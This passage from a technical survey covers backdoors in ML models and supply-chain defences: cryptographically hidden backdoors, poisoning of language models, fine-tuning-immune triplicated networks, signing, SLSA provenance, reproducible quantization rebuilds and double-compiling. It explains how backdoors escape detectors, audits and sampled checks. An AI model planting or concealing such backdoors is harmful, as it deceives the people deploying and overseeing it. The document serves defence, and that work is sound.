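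*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) attacks ordinary image classifiers by hiding a signal under random noise added to a trained network's final layers. Finding the signal would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detectors were correct 56% of the time on average (an advantage of 0.12).

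Choudhary and colleagues' proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that carries the same kind of noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such a clean model does not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already answered that the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it. That argument holds mathematically, but if the noise is noticeable, a buyer could still refuse every model that has it. The buyer would lose little, because honest suppliers have no reason to add the noise. Eggen and colleagues instead create their backdoor by strengthening a direction the network has already learned. They only conjecture that the result is undetectable, though it withstood five defences.

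*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned data can't achieve this kind of hiding. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, a defender with an equally large labelled sample can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights fitted the theorem, since the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographic. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the hardest part.

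Whether an attacker can protect a backdoor's trigger rule cryptographically depends on which part of the pipeline they can access. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data can't, but one who controls the random numbers, the weights or the compiled code might be able to.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might still be able to remove a backdoor that no test can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern.

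Suppose a model should compute 2x + 1, but an attacker has changed it to return 99 at x = 10. The defender can find the correct value without running the model at 10. They run it at two random points, say 2 and 6, get 5 and 13, and extend the line through those results to 10, which gives 21. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against occasional corrupted answers. The attacker can't prepare for the defender's inputs, because each one looks random and the model has to be right on most random inputs to pass an accuracy test.

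Extending the line magnifies errors. If the model had returned 13.1 instead of 13, the estimate would have been 21.2. In the basic theorem for *n* inputs, getting the corrected answer within δ of the ideal one requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the model's error on most of them can be at most 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the corrected answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for rules such as shallow decision trees. They need to know how the inputs are distributed, and they have no such result for photographs or language.

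The method needs only the model's answers, so in principle it would also work on a model that a compiler or chip had corrupted. The correcting program would have to run on something trustworthy, and the device would have to behave as a fixed function, which rules out a device with a trojan that counts its inputs.

Adding noise is a more general approach. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over random points near the input stops any small enough change from altering the answer much. However, a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the supplier can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, which makes the average wrong too.

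Any such method also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which the trigger is a random input and the defender must detect it. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, except for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden, where it is impossible.

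### Does provenance have to cover everything?

Ross Anderson, one of ImpNet's co-authors, drew the broadest conclusion from results like these. The group's post on Light Blue Touchpaper calls for assured provenance of the model, the compilation tools, the training data and the order of the batches: "in short, everything". Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. An attacker can act at any step.
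2. Checks before that step can't detect the backdoor.
3. Checks after it may be infeasible.
4. Nobody has a general way to remove a backdoor without finding it.
5. The owner therefore needs evidence of how every step was carried out.

Experiments, mostly in laboratories, support the first premise. The second is a matter of logic, and the third holds for some backdoors but not others. Even if all four premises are true, they establish only what an owner would need to rule out every backdoor. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the owner, since a shop that sorts holiday photographs can accept a risk that a hospital or a bank can't.

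Where the demand to check everything does apply, it covers more than files. An audit that confirmed the data, the code and the order of the batches would miss the Random Fourier Features attack, because the attacker altered only the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough.

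One objection is that testing behaviour takes fewer resources, which is often true. Testing also catches more than the argument's third premise might suggest, provided that testers use the deployed configuration. An auditor with the right chip, for example, would notice FloatDoor's insecure code. But ordinary tests only measure how often a model fails on ordinary inputs. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. That bound doesn't apply to an input that an attacker has constructed, and no feasible number of extra tests would find a 300-bit trigger by chance.

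Light fine-tuning is another alternative that takes little compute, and it worked well against several of the backdoors that depend on rounding. Choudhary and colleagues found it unreliable against their hidden signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to fine-tuning by placing three copies of it side by side and having a final unit take a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same, every gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. A user would probably notice that the model wasn't learning. Fine-tuning the released weights also can't remove a backdoor that a compiler or a chip adds afterwards.

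The most serious objection is that records can't make a dishonest supplier honest. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that signatures prove only that a model came from someone with the right key. More detailed records have the same weakness. A supplier who crafts weights to misbehave after quantization could publish a complete and truthful record of the data, training script, random numbers and resulting file. The backdoor would be in the script, and the record would help only if somebody read the script and understood what it did.

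The impossibility result applies to a defender who has only a single artefact. A record that ties an artefact to its inputs and its tool still lets the defender examine the step itself, and perhaps repeat it. It also narrows down who could have planted a backdoor discovered later. That may deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but it will do less to deter one that has already decided the attack is worth the consequences.

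## What signatures and provenance records prove

Someone with only a compiled file can't tell which weights or compiler produced it. The people who made the file can supply that information in signed records. The most basic record covers only the release of a model's files.

### Signing a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all of a model's files. For the digit classifier, the process would go like this:

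1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, including the weights and the layer description.
2. It writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the software also enters the signature in a public log.
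5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

A publisher can sign models with a long-term private key, but someone might steal it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* instead recommends signing each model with a new certificate that expires soon afterward and is tied to the login identity of a developer or training system.

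A publisher who watches the log can spot signatures that somebody else made with that identity, though only after the fact. The log's software stores entries in a Merkle tree, which means it hashes each entry, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier final hash can detect the tampering.

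A successful signature check shows that whoever controls the publisher's key or login released these exact bytes, and that nobody has changed them since. Such a check would have protected PyTorch's users in 2022 if their installation tool had required PyTorch's signature, because the stranger who uploaded torchtriton could not have produced one. It would not protect against a supplier who signs weights crafted to turn harmful after quantization.

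A signature also doesn't show what a file was made from. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) consider the common case in which a developer signs full-precision weights and someone else publishes a quantized version. That publisher can sign the quantized file, but could sign a backdoored one just as easily. Comparing the quantized file's hash with the original's doesn't help, because quantization changes the file even when no backdoor is added.

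A few large companies have adopted signing. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, reports that Nvidia signs all its own models in its NGC catalogue and that Google has been building a prototype. IBM signs its Granite language models, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing tool "alpha" in October 2025. Nobody appears to have measured what share of downloaded models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

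### Linking the steps

An attestation is a signed statement that a particular step ran with particular inputs, software or hardware. If every step in the pipeline has one, a verifier can trace a compiled file back to its training data. Here is such a chain for the digit classifier, with invented two-character hashes (real ones typically have 64 characters):

| Step | Signed by | Inputs | Tool | Output |
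|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Images a1, script a2 | Training software t1 | Model b1 |
| Format conversion | Developer | Model b1 | Converter t2 | Model c1 |
| Quantization | Phone maker | Model c1, sample images a3 | Quantizer t3 | 8-bit model d1 |
| Compilation | Phone maker | 8-bit model d1 | Compiler t4 | Library file e1 |

The verifier hashes the library on the phone and looks for an attestation that lists e1 as an output. That attestation lists d1 as the input, so a quantization attestation should list d1 as its output, and so on back to the images. If someone had swapped the 8-bit model for another before compilation, the compilation attestation would list an input that no earlier step had produced.

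If the phone maker doesn't provide the compilation attestation, the verifier can still trace d1 back to the training images but has no record connecting d1 to the library. The phone maker may have compiled a different model, or used a compiler that added a pattern detector. Signing the library would identify the phone maker as its publisher but wouldn't rule out either possibility.

Now suppose the attestation exists but the compiler is malicious, like the one Clifford and colleagues modified. The compiler reads d1, adds a backdoor and writes e1. The attestation correctly records that compiler t4 turned d1 into e1, so every check succeeds. Comparing t4 with the official release's hash can expose an altered copy of the compiler, but not a backdoor that a contributor slipped into the official release itself. If somebody later discovers that backdoor, the attestations will at least show which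 products were compiled with t4. Google (2025) expects records like these to automate much of the response to a compromise.

The attestation could also be false. A malicious compiler that writes its own attestation can list the official compiler's hash. To prevent this, a separate program has to observe the step and sign the attestation with a key that the compiler can't reach. The verifier then has to trust that program and the machine it runs on.

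### What the standards cover

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework that grades how far a user can trust such records. SLSA's *Build* describes the four levels in version 1.2:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, but easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
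| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build by insiders or other users |

Level 3 gives strong evidence that a release archive came from the official source. That would have made the XZ Utils attack harder, because the line that started the attack was only in the release archives. But the attacker could also commit files to the repository, and might have put the line there instead.

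SLSA Level 3 also stops a malicious compiler from forging the record, but not from adding a backdoor to its output. The record may not mention the compiler, because even Level 3 requires only a "best effort" to list every file used during a build. Another field identifies the build service, with an identifier that stands for everything the user has to trust, including the service's hardware and staff.

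SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft, would cover more of this. It describes checks on the build machine at startup and, at the highest level, hardware that can attest to the machine's state. Another set of requirements would cover software obtained from third parties. Version 1.2 was still current in November 2026, and SLSA warns that it may change or abandon the draft.

A bill of materials lists a product's components, while a provenance record describes how the product was made. CycloneDX is a widely used format for bills of materials, and Ecma International adopted version 1.7 as an international standard, *ECMA-424* (2025). CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists fields for a machine learning model's parent models, datasets, performance and known limitations, but none specifically for a compiler, quantizer, driver or chip. The bill of materials can link to a separate "formulation"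 record, which, according to CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to MBOM*, can describe how anything came to be.

The CycloneDX project planned to release version 2.0 of its format for bills of materials in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version will let manufacturers trace a component's materials back to the mine. Those records could show where a chip came from, but not whether someone altered its circuits. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes an AI extension to SPDX, another format for bills of materials.

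Official guidance now also covers more than the model's weights. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May. The list includes the model's hash, a description of its lineage and the system's software dependencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, its infrastructure section also includes a link to a bill of materials for specialised AI hardware, if one exists.

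These are the closest fields in each scheme for four parts of the pipeline that can add or activate a backdoor:

| Scheme | Compiler | Quantizer | Driver | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signature | None | None | None | Planned field for hardware used |
| SLSA 1.2 | Build dependencies, best effort | The same, if someone treats quantization as a build | Only the build machine's, as part of the build service | Only the build machine's, as part of the build service |
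| CycloneDX 1.7 | Optional formulation record | Optional formulation record | General list of software components | Hardware bill of materials |
| G7 minimum elements | Software dependencies or infrastructure | Model lineage or dependencies | Software dependencies or infrastructure | Link to a hardware bill of materials |

The author chooses whether to include most of these entries. Even a complete entry only identifies a component. A chip containing the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would have the same model number as a clean one.

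Liu and Tsai found one proposal that names the quantizer, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It records hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. But the tool's hash doesn't show how the tool was built, so a verifier with a different kind of machine can't recreate it. None of the specifications they examined requires the record to link the quantized file to the calibration data, the statistics that guide the rounding. They also surveyed 198 popular repositories of quantized models, and none recorded enough to meet their standard for rebuilding the files.

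The G7 list is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also updated their general list for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian copy, from ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

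### Atlas and Sentry

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that produces attestations automatically, because writing them by hand for every training run would be slow and error-prone. A program runs alongside each step, hashes its input and output files, and records the settings. The step runs in a protected area of the processor, which also supplies the key that signs the attestation. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so changing an old one would break the links to it.

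Atlas sends the attestations to a public log based on Sigstore's. Before a step uses a file, a verification service compares the file's hash with a known-good value and checks who signed the attestation. It then checks the processor's evidence about the earlier step and traces the file's history as far back as the user's policy requires.

The researchers tested Atlas while fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Reusing earlier checks and running several at once cut verification time by up to half. These measurements are preliminary, and the researchers argue that the system is secure but did not test it against attacks. Atlas also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and the researchers acknowledge gaps in support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators. If an approved compiler were malicious, Atlas would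 still accurately record that it was used.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) deals with a different problem, the time it takes to check a large model whenever someone loads it. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Conventional hashing is slow because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU, and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

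On an Nvidia A6000, the fastest version of this method was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for the hash function SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. For the more common SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the method was at most about 30 times as fast on that GPU. Checking the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL model took only 54 MB of extra memory.

Sentry can also check training data as it arrives in random order. It hashes each example separately and adds up the results, discarding anything that overflows a fixed size. If three examples have the 16-bit hashes 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000, they add up to 80,000 in any order, which leaves 14,464 after subtracting 65,536. Sentry's real hashes each consist of 32 such numbers. With small batches of CIFAR-10 images, this check took 13% of the time needed to prepare the data, compared with 41% when a CPU did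 the hashing.

The sum is the same in any order, so a data-ordering attack would pass this check. The model check covers only the weights, so it would miss added operations such as ImpNet's pattern detector. Gan and Ghodsi designed that check to detect tampering before a model reaches GPU memory, so it does not cover later bit flips.

### Reusing evidence after a change

Each attestation or test result describes one version of a pipeline, but developers change their pipelines constantly. Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so teams often reuse old results. In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied when this is safe. They consider a signed test result valid for a new version if it meets six conditions:

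- A party authorised to run that test signed it.
- The rules for the test are the same as before.
- The model's intended use and risk level are the same.
- Everything the test is declared to depend on has the same hash as before.
- The result has not expired.
- The model passed.

The researchers built a release gate, a program that blocks a new version unless every required test has a valid result. They tried nine ways of getting past it, such as reusing a result from another deployment or letting the model's developers sign their own test. The gate blocked eight. A simpler gate that checked for signed, passing results blocked only three, and one that trusted the software scheduling the tests blocked one. The manipulation that got past all three involved a test with an undeclared dependency.

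To find out how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine learning pipelines. All the pipelines used DVC, a tool that reruns a step only when one of its declared dependencies changes. The researchers looked for changes after which DVC would have reused an outdated result, and compared its rule with two stricter ones:

| What triggers a rerun | Steps rerun | Changes with an outdated result, code and settings only | The same, counting software environment |
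|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also any code the step imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An outdated result is not necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes would plausibly have altered the result. That suggests a real problem in about 1.2% of all changes. The last column probably overstates the risk further, because it assumes that any change to the listed software packages affects every step. Steps that evaluate a model were the most affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date.

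One example is the pipeline that estimates home values for property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the script that measures how fair the estimates are. They had not declared that script as a dependency, so DVC would have reused the old measurements. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes made before the developers declared their scripts that August, and in none of the 141 changes made afterwards.

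Any test of a deployed model's behaviour depends on the compiler, quantizer, driver and chip. Suppose a developer scans a model for backdoors but declares only the weights as a dependency. If the developer then switches compilers, the old scan still meets all six conditions, even if the new compiler activates a backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues built. If the developer had also declared the compiler, the switch would require a new scan, but that scan would also have to work on the compiled model.

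Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also suggest rerunning a random sample of the reused tests to find undeclared dependencies. If a team reruns a share ρ of them for each release, the chance of missing a particular undeclared dependency over *n* releases is (1 − ρ)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ρ = 10% and 20 releases, that is about 12%. But the formula assumes that the rerun gives a different result, and a backdoor that needs a trigger leaves ordinary test results almost unchanged.

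## Rebuilding the deployed model to check it against its source

A publisher can sign a record saying that it made an 8-bit file from a particular set of weights, but the signature doesn't prove the claim is true. Anyone with the same weights and an uncompromised copy of the same tool can test the claim with a bit-for-bit rebuild, which means repeating the step and comparing the two files. If every bit matches, the published file is what the step produces. In the digit classifier's chain of records, a rebuilder would quantize model c1 again and check that the result has the hash d1.

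Debian, a version of Linux with tens of thousands of software packages, does this routinely. Each time it builds a package, it records the build environment, including tool versions. A separate service recreates that environment, rebuilds the package from source and compares the results. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages must pass this check before entering the version being prepared for release. An update that breaks the check for an existing package is also held back. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that the service had by then reproduced over 98% of packages on every type of processor.

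Getting this far took about a decade of engineering, because ordinary builds differ in harmless ways. A package may contain the build time, the folder name, or a list of files in whatever order the computer read them. Developers removed many of these differences and recorded the settings that still mattered.

A rebuild checks the step that turned the source into the deployed model, but it assumes the source itself is sound. In the XZ Utils attack, the line that activated the malicious code was in the release archive, so a faithful rebuild from that archive would have produced the same compromised library.

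### What determines a quantized file

Liu and Tsai applied the idea to quantized models in the GGUF format. They treat a published file *Q* as the output of a function:

*Q* = T(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*).

- *W* is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model.
- *C* is the calibration data, a set of statistics about which weights matter most.
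- *M* is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces.
- *E* is the build environment, including the version of the quantization tool, the compiler that built it, and the type of processor.

A rebuild is conclusive only if these five inputs always produce the same file. If two uncompromised environments can produce different files, a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the published one.

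Liu and Tsai surveyed 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information to rebuild the model. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, counting weights in the original developer's repository. That number falls to 111 if the GGUF repository itself must supply the full-precision weights.

The zero partly reflects how strict the test was. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its metadata alone. The researchers also read the model cards, which are the publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen gave the version of the quantization tool, but none gave the compiler, processor and floating-point settings used to build it. Someone could still rebuild a file by guessing the environment, so the researchers tried this with some of the files.

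### The two missing settings

They chose eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. The table shows how many of the rebuilt files had exactly the same weights as the published ones. (x86 processors are the Intel type, and arm64 processors are the type in phones and recent Apple computers.)

| Files | Using the model card alone | With two missing settings, x86 | With two missing settings, arm64 |
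|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One missing setting was the full recipe, since the card names only a standard preset. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had stored 75 to 100 of the tensors (tables of weights) in other formats. The published file lists these formats, so a rebuilder can copy them. Doing so reproduced all 23 quantized versions that the publisher offered of the smallest model, none of which could be reproduced from the preset names alone.

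The other setting controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It can round after each operation or only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 comes out as

1.23 − 1.23 = 0 with two roundings, and 1.2321 − 1.23 = 0.0021 with one.

This matters when the tool searches for the best scale for a block of weights. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the tool picks, and that can change the integers stored for the whole block.

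The 4-bit Qwen2.5 file could not be reproduced in any of the six environments the researchers tried, because it was made with an older version of the tool that adapts to the processor of the machine it is built on. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files failed to match because of one tensor in each. Some blocks in these tensors contain only zeros, which the two types of processor store as different bytes with the same value.

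The researchers also recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the text collection linked in its model card, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the originals. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the original statistics and a hash to identify them, not just a description of how to make them.

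The rounding problem is easy to fix. Liu and Tsai built llama.cpp, the program that does the quantizing, so that it always rounded after each operation. Two types of processor then produced identical files in all four formats tested, whereas only one format had matched with the default settings. The fix had no measurable effect on the model's quality. Somebody had already proposed it to llama.cpp's developers, but they had not adopted it by September 2026.

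Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantization and post their results in a public log, so that ordinary users could rely on the check without doing it themselves. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false claim.

Compiled models can be harder to reproduce than quantized ones. Nvidia's TensorRT times several versions of each operation on the user's GPU and keeps the fastest. When two take about the same time, background activity on the computer can affect which one it keeps. Nvidia's *Precision Control* warns that repeated builds therefore typically don't produce bit-identical results. TensorRT can save its choices in a file and reuse them for the next build, which removes this cause of variation. Anyone rebuilding the model would need that file from the publisher and would still have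 to test whether everything else matched.

### How much tampering honest differences can hide

A rebuilder who doesn't know the publisher's environment may get a slightly different file, and can then ask whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai measured both on a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

Between two honest 4-bit builds, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored integer by one step typically moves a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, so a rebuilder can look for tampering by counting the weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations. But this count also varied between honest builds, from 0.018% to 0.19% of the weights, depending on which environments the researchers compared. A rebuilder who has to allow for all of those environments can't reject a file with a count below 0.19%, so an attacker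 could alter about two million weights without being detected this way. If the rebuilder knows which two environments are being compared, that number falls to about 200,000.

These figures assume the attacker places the changes at random. An attacker who picks only weights with unusually small steps could hide about 4.7 million changes, though these would have less effect on the model. The count would also miss a few large changes, but the rebuilder can catch those by checking the largest difference.

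Small, targeted changes to the weights passed every one of these tests. By slightly altering the weights that represent one word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. The attack changed the answer to a known prompt and used no hidden trigger, but it shows that statistical comparison can't replace an exact match. If untampered builds are always identical, comparing hashes will reveal even a single altered weight.

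An exact rebuild with an honest tool would also expose a file made by a malicious tool such as QuRA, which hides a backdoor in the choice of which way to round weights. It would not expose the crafted weights that Egashira and colleagues published, because an honest tool turns them into the same harmful file every time. The test also doesn't show whether the publisher chose the calibration data in good faith, only that the published file was made with it.

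### Checking only a sample

Rebuilding a whole model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to check some randomly chosen blocks. Let *N* be the number of blocks in the file, *m* the number an attacker has altered and *k* the number of checks. Each check misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, so the chance that at least one check finds something is

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

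With 100 altered blocks in a million, 30,000 checks give

1 − 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 95%.

That is only 3% of the file. But if the attacker has altered a single block, the same 30,000 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. The formula allows the verifier to pick the same block twice, which matters when the sample is large. Without repeats, finding a single altered block with 95% confidence takes 950,000 checks, which saves little over checking every block.

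| Altered blocks in a million | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread damage but poor at finding a precise attack. The altered word in Liu and Tsai's experiment occupies a row of 1,536 weights, or six blocks of 256. A verifier would have to check about 39% of the model to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those blocks.

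For a model with seven billion weights and 100 altered blocks, Liu and Tsai calculate that about 810,000 checks would be enough. The hashes linking the checked blocks to the signed file could take up to 0.65 GB. The verifier also needs the matching original weights. If the developer signed them as one file, checking that signature means downloading all 14 GB, and at that point it makes more sense to rebuild everything.

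### Who checks the compiler?

A rebuilder who uses the same compromised compiler as the publisher will get the same backdoor and report a match. Reading the compiler's source can't rule this out, because in Thompson's attack the source is clean and the malicious code survives only in the executable.

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes a test for this, which he proved correct in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler to check whether the first one matches its source. Call the suspect executable A, its published source S and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, the developers made A by compiling S with an earlier build of S. The test then goes as follows:

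1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something in the build is uncontrolled, and the developers need to fix that first. (A compromised compiler can pass this step by copying its backdoor.)
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will not look like A, because two compilers normally translate the same source into different machine code. But B should behave identically to the build that produced A, because both are translations of S. Similarly, if two C compilers compile a program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result, they will produce different files, but both files will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is a file. Given the same source, B should write exactly the file that the developers' build wrote, so C should equal A. If A contains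 a self-copying backdoor that isn't in S, B and C will lack it, and C will not match A.

The test depends on these assumptions:

- T contains nothing that would interfere with this particular test. The same goes for the computers, the comparison program and the means of obtaining the files.
- T can compile S correctly, including any unusual language features that S uses.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. T itself need not be.

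If the developers built A with a different compiler, such as an older version, step 2 uses that compiler's source instead. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC, and it identified the one he had deliberately compromised, a small Lisp compiler.

Using T for everything instead would move all the trust to T, which may also be slow or lack features. With double compilation, an attacker has to compromise both compilers in a compatible way, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Another objection is that two compilers may share flaws, since programmers in experiments who worked independently from one specification made some of the same mistakes. Wheeler answers that two compilers might well share an accidental bug, but are very unlikely to share a deliberate, self-copying backdoor by chance.

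A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, and someone still has to read the source. Wheeler cites a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally reveal this. He also considers applying the method to chips, but comparing two circuits is much harder than comparing two files, and suppliers often forbid customers to examine the design.

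Because TVM doesn't compile itself, an ordinary rebuild can show whether its executable matches its public source, and double-compiling can check the C++ compiler used for that rebuild. Together, the two tests would detect a tampered copy of TVM. They would not detect ImpNet's code if a contributor put it in the official source, because every honest rebuild would include it. Outsiders can't run either test on a proprietary compiler because they don't have its source.

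### Proving that the output matches the input

Translation validation checks the result of each compilation without assuming the compiler is trustworthy. A separate program takes the model before and after a compilation step and tries to prove that the two versions give the same output for every possible input.

Suppose the compiler introduces the error from the earlier example, so a model that should compute 2x + 1 returns 99 at x = 10. If x is a 32-bit integer, a random test has about one chance in four billion of finding it. An automated solver can search for any x at which the original and compiled formulas differ, and it will return 10. Doing the same for a network with ImpNet would mean searching for the trigger.

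Solvers can't answer that question directly for a large network, so validators break the problem up. They match small groups of operations in the two versions and prove each match separately. An added pattern detector would have no counterpart in the original, so the proof would fail. A proof can also fail because a legitimate optimisation was too complicated for the validator, which makes false alarms the main practical drawback.

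A formally verified compiler comes with a single proof that it translates every program correctly. Clifford and colleagues argue that inspecting a compiled model can be reliable only if someone proves both that the compiler's optimisations are sound and that the file being inspected came from them. A proof about the compiler's source code establishes only the first. They also point out that the software used to construct such proofs could itself be compromised. Independent proof checkers reduce that risk, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

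Verified compilers exist for ordinary languages such as C, and AI is making them faster to produce. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in six weeks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes another project in which software generated the proofs. A verified C compiler would help with neural networks only if the network's compiler produces C code, and then only in the last stage of compilation.

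### What has been proved about neural network compilers

Most recent work proves individual parts of a compiler correct. At the graph level, *TensorRight* (2025) automatically verifies rewrite rules, the patterns a compiler uses to replace one group of operations with an equivalent one. Its method was first applied to the rules in XLA, Google's compiler. *Axon* (2026) adapts the method to check a compiler that reorders operations and builds instruction sequences for an accelerator.

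These proofs can treat numbers as exact. Axon, for example, relies on the rule that *a* × *x* + *a* × *y* equals *a* × (*x* + *y*), which rounding can break. A rewrite proved correct this way may still change the last digits of a result, and Chen and colleagues needed only changes that small to build a backdoor that compilation switches on.

At the next stage, the compiler maps parts of the model onto the accelerator's built-in operations. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025) generates this part of the compiler from a description of the chip's instructions, and proves that the instructions it selects are equivalent to the original operations. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, check mappings written by others. Their system, Bolt, compares the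 original operation with a formal model of what the hardware does, and needs no information from the compiler.

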